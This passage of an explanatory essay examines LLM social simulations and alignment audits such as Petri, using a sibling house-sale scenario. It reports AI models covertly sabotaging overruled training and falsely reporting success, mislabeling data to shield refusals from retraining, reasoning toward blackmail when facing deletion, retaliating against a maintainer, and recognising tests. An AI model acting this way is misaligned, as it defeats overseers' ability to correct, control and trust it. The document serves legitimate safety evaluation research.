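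In a classroom discussion about the ethics of AI in hiring, with 20 people in five groups, the agents held on to their initial opinions more than the students did. Researchers therefore can't correct for agents' excessive agreement by subtracting a fixed amount.

Even a perfect match in the average result can hide large differences. Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, compared 500 human chats about the card puzzle with agent groups solving similar ones. Groups of three Qwen3-14B agents improved their average score by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as the human groups. The changes behind that average were very different:

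| | People | Qwen3-14B agents |
|---|---|---|
| Started wrong, ended right | 27.1% | 54.5% |
| Started right, ended wrong | 19.6% | 62.0% |

Agents generally followed the majority more often than people did, shared fewer ideas that only one member had thought of, and settled on an answer sooner. The models were small, so stronger ones may do better. But the table shows why a simulation can match a human group's outcome and still fail to predict what would happen if, for example, one member became more stubborn.

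Deliberately making simulated people more difficult has not solved the problem either. Kamoi and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to include misunderstandings, interruptions and similar behaviour as often as they had occurred earlier in a real meeting. When it generated one turn per call, its conversations scored 1.3 out of 10 for collaboration, compared with 5.7 for the real ones. Fine-tuning on human conversations raised the score to 5.7, but the characters then repeated themselves too much. In one example, a manager, a designer and a colleague say little more than "Exactly", "That's right" and "Okay" to each other.

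Jang and colleagues also compared agents with a real public debate. In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens discussed whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built 498 agents from survey respondents' records, matching the panel on initial opinion, sex and age.

Among panel members who took a side, 57.0% initially wanted to resume construction. Among the six models' agents, the initial share ranged from 29% to 89%. The panel's share was 59.3% before its three-day discussion and 59.2% afterwards, while all six simulations ended with a majority for stopping construction. The simulated discussion was much less extensive than the real one, which included expert presentations and moderators, but that can't explain the wrong initial shares.

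Recognizing the real case doesn't explain the models' failure either. All six knew that the real panel had recommended resuming construction, but giving the plant a fictional name brought none of them more than two points closer to the panel.

### What simulations can already be used for

In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat five problems with these simulations as solvable: too little diversity, bias, sycophancy, human-like results from non-human mechanisms, and poor performance in new situations. Their suggestions include fine-tuning models on social science data and using detailed interviews instead of short demographic profiles. They think simulations are already good enough for pilot studies and for exploring ideas, where a false lead does little harm.

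The best evidence for the simulations is a 2024 test on 70 experiments with representative samples of Americans. GPT-4's predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in the experiments' average effects, after an adjustment for measurement error. Ordinary people's predictions accounted for 84%.

This is impressive, but GPT-4 was predicting how people would respond, not playing them in a conversation. A forecaster needs knowledge of human behaviour, and a model can supply it as long as it has not already seen the results. A model playing a character with the same knowledge may just act out the textbook finding. A researcher who only wants to know whether siblings would sell could therefore ask a model for a forecast instead of simulating the conversation.

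In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt three foreign-policy experiments with groups of GPT-4o agents that either deliberated as equals or advised a leader. The experiments tested whether people take more risks to avoid losses, see hostile intent behind costly incidents, and distrust a proposal because an adversary made it.

In five of six comparisons, the effects had the same direction as in the human groups. If the six were independent, guessing the directions at random would match at least five of them 11% of the time. The clearest match was in the comparison on losses, which used a version of a famous epidemic problem that GPT-4o had very probably seen in training.

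The simulation was much worse at predicting who would be affected. Tests of whether an effect depended on personal characteristics produced six significant results only among people, 11 only among agents, and none in both. When Zhu and colleagues added simulated data on individuals to small, unrepresentative human samples, the estimates improved in only 40.7% of draws. They recommend using simulations to choose which experiments to run on people, which seems about right.

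Stronger claims need better validation. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 papers that used interacting agents to model human behaviour. Only 12 used human data as a main test, and many judged their simulations by whether the behaviour seemed believable. Larooij and Törnberg instead ask whether the output is accurate enough for the model's intended purpose. By that standard, an invented family argument could be accurate enough to pilot an interview study but not to forecast how many families will sell.

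*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), the published version, adds that even a good match shows only one way a pattern could arise. The Qwen3-14B groups are a good example, since they reached the human average by changing position far more often than people did.

### Is it a finding that Ben hides the deposit?

If Ben's assigned motive is to keep the deposit secret and he does so in 95 of 100 runs, the researcher has learned that the actor model follows instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* gives a similar example about contributions to a shared fund. Making most agents selfish would dictate the result if the study is about people in general, but is appropriate if the study is about selfish people. Likewise, Ben's motive is acceptable in a study of how sisters respond to a secretive brother, but not in a study of whether brothers keep such secrets.

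The sisters' responses may be a finding only where their own prompts leave the outcome open. Carla's motive includes wanting to see their mother's papers, so her reaching for the drawer, like Ben's silence, is not a finding. But the sisters' prompts don't determine whether Carla still votes to sell after finding the receipt, or whether Ana forgives Ben.

The auditors' rule applies here too. An instruction counts as steering if the simulation could run without it but the reported behaviour would probably disappear. To test this, the researcher can keep the deposit in Ben's prompt but delete his wish to hide it. If Ben still hides the deposit in most runs, he is not just following an instruction, although this may only show how the model predicts a man like him would behave.

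The set-up could also suggest the ending to the model. The locked desk, hidden key and nervous brother closely resemble a detective story, even though the siblings' argument is not a famous experiment. An actor model may have Carla pursue the receipt because detective stories usually end with someone finding the evidence. Replacing the desk with an unopened folder of bank statements would test this.

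The researcher still needs human participants to learn how people behave. Groups of three volunteers could play the siblings with the same scene and private motives. They would not be a real family, but their task would be close to that of the agents. Suppose that learning about the deposit cuts the share of groups that agree to sell from 70% to 10% in the simulation, and from 60% to 35% among the volunteers. The simulation would correctly show that agreement falls, but the simulated sisters would be far less forgiving than the volunteers. It could still help the researcher decide which of several confessions by Ben to test on the next volunteers, but it could not predict how many of them would forgive him.

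## What the simulations show about AI models

The simulated sisters may forgive Ben less often than volunteers would, but their lines are still real output from a language model. A run that says little about families can therefore be good evidence about the model, depending on what the researcher wants to conclude. The 95 runs in 100 where Ben hides the deposit could be used to support three conclusions:

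| Conclusion | Evidence it needs beyond the 95 runs |
|---|---|
| The model can play a man who keeps a secret. | Other secrets, other scenes and sisters played by unfamiliar models |
| The model would hide such things from people who use it as an assistant. | Runs in which nobody tells it to hide anything, in conditions it cannot distinguish from real use |
| A group of these models would hide things from one another. | Runs of the whole group, with different roles and different mixes of members |

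### Ability with unfamiliar partners

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that tested how well agents cooperate with strangers. "Mixed-motive" means the characters' interests partly overlap and partly conflict. In the five settings, merchants haggled over prices, friends chose a pub, workers decided whether to strike, two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants played games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

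Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B. The 25 teams submitted only the software around it, such as a memory or a way of doing calculations. They could practise on public scenes, but the organisers scored the agents on 14 scenes they had not seen. In "resident" mode, copies of a team's agent made up most of the group. In "visitor" mode, the agent joined a group made up mostly of other characters and had to adapt to their habits.

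The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline. Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scene required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenes, which suggests they had tuned the agents too closely to those scenes.

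A high score on an unseen scene is decent evidence that an agent has an ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because better software or a newer model might succeed. The contest also can't show whether an agent would cooperate in real use, since the teams knew that the organisers were scoring cooperation.

### One player with a different goal

A group can fail even when nearly all its members behave as intended. Fauchard and colleagues found an example in their July 2026 Werewolf experiments, in which they changed one player's goal. They ran 30 games for each combination of role, model and goal (the usual one, survival, or sabotage of the player's own team).

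With Qwen 3.5 27B, the village won 70% of games when everyone had the usual goal, 73% when one ordinary villager cared only about surviving, and 33% when that villager was a saboteur. A Doctor with the survival goal did far more damage, lowering the village's win rate by up to 37 points. Qwen's Doctor protected itself 38.0% of the time with this goal and 5.7% with the usual one. The harm done by the same selfish instruction therefore depended on the player's role, which testing the player alone would not have shown.

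The paper's title is *Even More Deception*, but none of its measures counts lies. They cover:

- how often players reveal their role or how they used their power, based on phrases that the team collected by hand
- whether private reasoning and public statements differ in content from one goal to another
- how players vote
- whether the other players, asked twice a day, think someone has an unusual goal.

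A Seer who keeps quiet about a Werewolf can look the same on the first measure as one who accuses an innocent villager. More than 90% of the time, the other players answered that nobody had an unusual goal.

The private reasoning formed a separate cluster for each goal, while the public statements mostly overlapped. Fauchard and colleagues conclude that the players hid their strategies. But each player's prompt included its goal, and players often repeated that goal in their reasoning ("My sole objective is survival"), which could partly explain the clusters. The win rates and the Doctor's choices are better evidence that behaviour changed.

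The experimenters assigned the goal, so the results show how much harm such a player could do but don't measure how likely a model is to develop such a goal. Each game also had only one deviating player, so the results don't cover alliances that several might form.

### Audits that simulate a workplace

To study what a model does without an assigned goal, researchers use alignment audits, in which one model simulates the surroundings and another is under test. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, works like this:

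1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes the situation to test.
2. An auditor model turns it into a scene. It writes the target's standing instructions, the users' messages and the results of any tools the target calls.
3. The target, the model under test, responds.
4. A judge model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception.

So the auditor is the environment model and also plays every person in the scene. The target normally plays an AI assistant or agent, which is much closer to its real use than playing Ben is.

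The latest version, Petri 3.0, lets researchers change the auditor and the target separately. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) dates the release to May 2026, when an independent nonprofit took over development.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a Petri simulation of an AI company where the target model worked as a research agent. The team was about to train another model in a way that would remove that model's ability to report on itself. According to the simulated message history, the agent had objected and the project lead had overruled it. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the data for this step with zeros, so the training changed nothing, and reported that the training had succeeded. It admitted the swap only when the lead asked direct questions.

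Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. The other ten models never interfered covertly in a total of 200 runs, although they often did so openly. With only 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's true rate of covert interference could plausibly be between 34% and 74%. Lynch and colleagues also found the scenario by searching for failures, partly with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results can't be used to forecast real use or rank the models fairly.

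### How often models recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family scored highest. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on how well models notice tests without being asked, assuming the models answer honestly.

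How often models voice a suspicion unprompted depends heavily on the model and the scene. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic report in which the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced a suspicion in 60% of runs, and models from other developers did so in at most 10%. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, found such suspicions in 19% of hazardous tasks that called for a single response and 6% of those where the model acted step by step.

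A model may notice that it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of any of six models. This doesn't prove that the models use the difference, but it makes it hard to tell whether a model that voices no suspicion has noticed the test.

The character a model plays may also affect whether it notices a test. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), a character written as wary of exploitation asked whether the evaluator was "cataloging my ethical framework". A suspicious Carla might therefore spot a test that an easy-going Ana, played by the same model, would miss. The evidence is thin, since each character answered each question only once.

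### Recognition can improve or worsen behaviour

A common worry is that models behave better when they know someone is testing them. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

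Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware* shows that the effect of eval awareness depends on what the model thinks the scene is for. Gemini took fewer unethical actions when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and more when it thought the scene was a puzzle or a role-play. In one scenario, where an executive who is having an affair is about to delete the AI, Gemini reasoned that this was a "classic puzzle setup" whose solution was blackmail. Tests like this can therefore overstate harmful behaviour as well as understate it.

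These are correlations, and differences between the scenes could explain them. A model may voice suspicion mostly in the least believable scenes, which could also differ in how tempting they are. Experiments that add or remove the stated suspicion have had mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that this changed the rate of covert actions in one experiment but had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models in another.

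### Making the scenes more realistic

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and gave the seed instructions more concrete detail. Together, these changes reduced voiced suspicion by a median of 47.3% on Claude models. They also placed the opportunities to misbehave later and among more ordinary material, and some models missed them. A transcript with less misbehavior may therefore mean only that the target didn't notice the opportunity.

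Another approach gives the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Anthropic reports that this raised the share of comparisons in which a model mistook the audit for real use from 4.6% to 32.8%, where 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable. The rate at which targets cheated on their tasks did not change significantly, so there is no clear evidence that the earlier, less realistic audits were wrong about cheating. Dish, an add-on for Petri 3.0, runs the target inside the software that surrounds it in real use.

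### Does a model told to lie reveal only obedience?

Ben's prompt tells him to keep the secret, so the 95 runs provide almost no evidence about whether the model would deceive its own users. Researchers have several ways to address this limitation, which help to different degrees.

Simulations can leave out an assigned motive. In *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, Pham (2025) had four models play two games. In one of the games, all four chose deception over confession without any instruction to deceive. They were therefore not obeying a direct instruction, but the game was adversarial and so gave them a reason to deceive. The sabotage scenario has a similar weakness, because in the simulated history Gemini had already objected to the training.

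The auditor can also put pressure on the model it is testing. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes Gram, a Google tool based on Petri. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of scenarios when the auditor only simulated the setting, and in up to 8% when it tried to provoke them.

Varying one sentence at a time is more informative. In one Gram scenario, Gemini summarised a budget that recommended replacing it. Removing a sentence that threatened to wipe its weights cut the sabotage rate from 6.2% to 0.2%. The sentence clearly had an effect, but this could be because it threatened the model or because it made the scene read like a story about a rogue AI.

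Lynch and colleagues ran a cleaner version of this test, in which models read transcripts and judged whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 had complied with an instruction. It had refused on ethical grounds in every transcript, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time when it was told that the "non-compliant" label would be used to train such refusals away, and 3.3% of the time when it was told that the "compliant" label would be used that way. Nobody had told it to protect the refusals, so obedience is a poor explanation for the difference. The rate could be different in a real training pipeline, because the transcripts concerned issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important and some judges suspected manipulation.

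A third method compares unprompted behaviour with role-play on the same task. The Gemini researchers used coding tasks from Google's own safety research, some of which involved software that monitors models like Gemini. Without added prompts, none of the three Gemini models schemed, or covertly worked against its overseers. When the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview a hidden goal, such as winning legal personhood for language models, it schemed more often than the baseline in every test. The comparison separates obedience from unprompted behaviour quite well and shows that the tests can detect scheming when it occurs. But a model that readily adopts a hidden goal is still a risk if someone else writes its prompt.

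Those tasks also give partial evidence on whether behaviour carries over to real tools, since the models worked on real code with standard developer tools, although in a sandbox. *SchemeArena* (2026) also separates voluntary scheming from scheming with guidance, but it can't provide such evidence because GPT-4o simulates all the tool results. Lynch and colleagues cite a case outside the laboratory, in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The incident shows that such behaviour can happen with real tools, but nobody knows how many other agents accepted a rejection without retaliating.

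The house sale could become a test of this kind. The model would act as the siblings' shared assistant instead of playing Ben, and would find the deposit receipt in their email. Carla would then ask it whether anything could prevent a sale. The researcher would run this both with and without an earlier request from Ben to keep quiet. If the assistant hides the receipt only when Ben has asked it to, it is deferring to him. If it hides the receipt in both versions, obedience to Ben can't explain it, and the researcher can repeat the test with a real email program.

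### What clean runs prove

A single harmful run shows that a behaviour is possible under that run's conditions. Someone should still read the transcript, because a Petri auditor sometimes writes the start of the target's reply, including misaligned reasoning, and the judge can misread a scene.

Clean runs are weaker evidence. If a behaviour occurs with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of not seeing it in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with no events at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

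*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Runs without a single event | The true rate could still be up to |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ten models never covertly sabotaged the training in 20 runs each. Their average rate of covert sabotage is probably below 1.5%, but any one of them could have a rate of up to 14%. Even a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 incidents in a million such tasks.

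The bound also applies only to the scenes sampled. If the assistant never hides the receipt in 300 runs of the email test, its true rate of hiding it in that test is probably below 1%, but it might still hide a serious error in its own code. Running 300 different scenes once each would bound the average rate across the collection they came from, but the researcher chose that collection, and real users will bring situations outside it.

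The bound is weaker still if the assistant can tell that it is being tested. Suppose it recognises the test in 180 of the 300 runs and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 120 runs are evidence about situations it takes to be real, and the rate of bad behaviour in those situations could be as high as 2.5%. If it recognises the test every time, the 300 clean runs set no limit on what it does with a real family's email.
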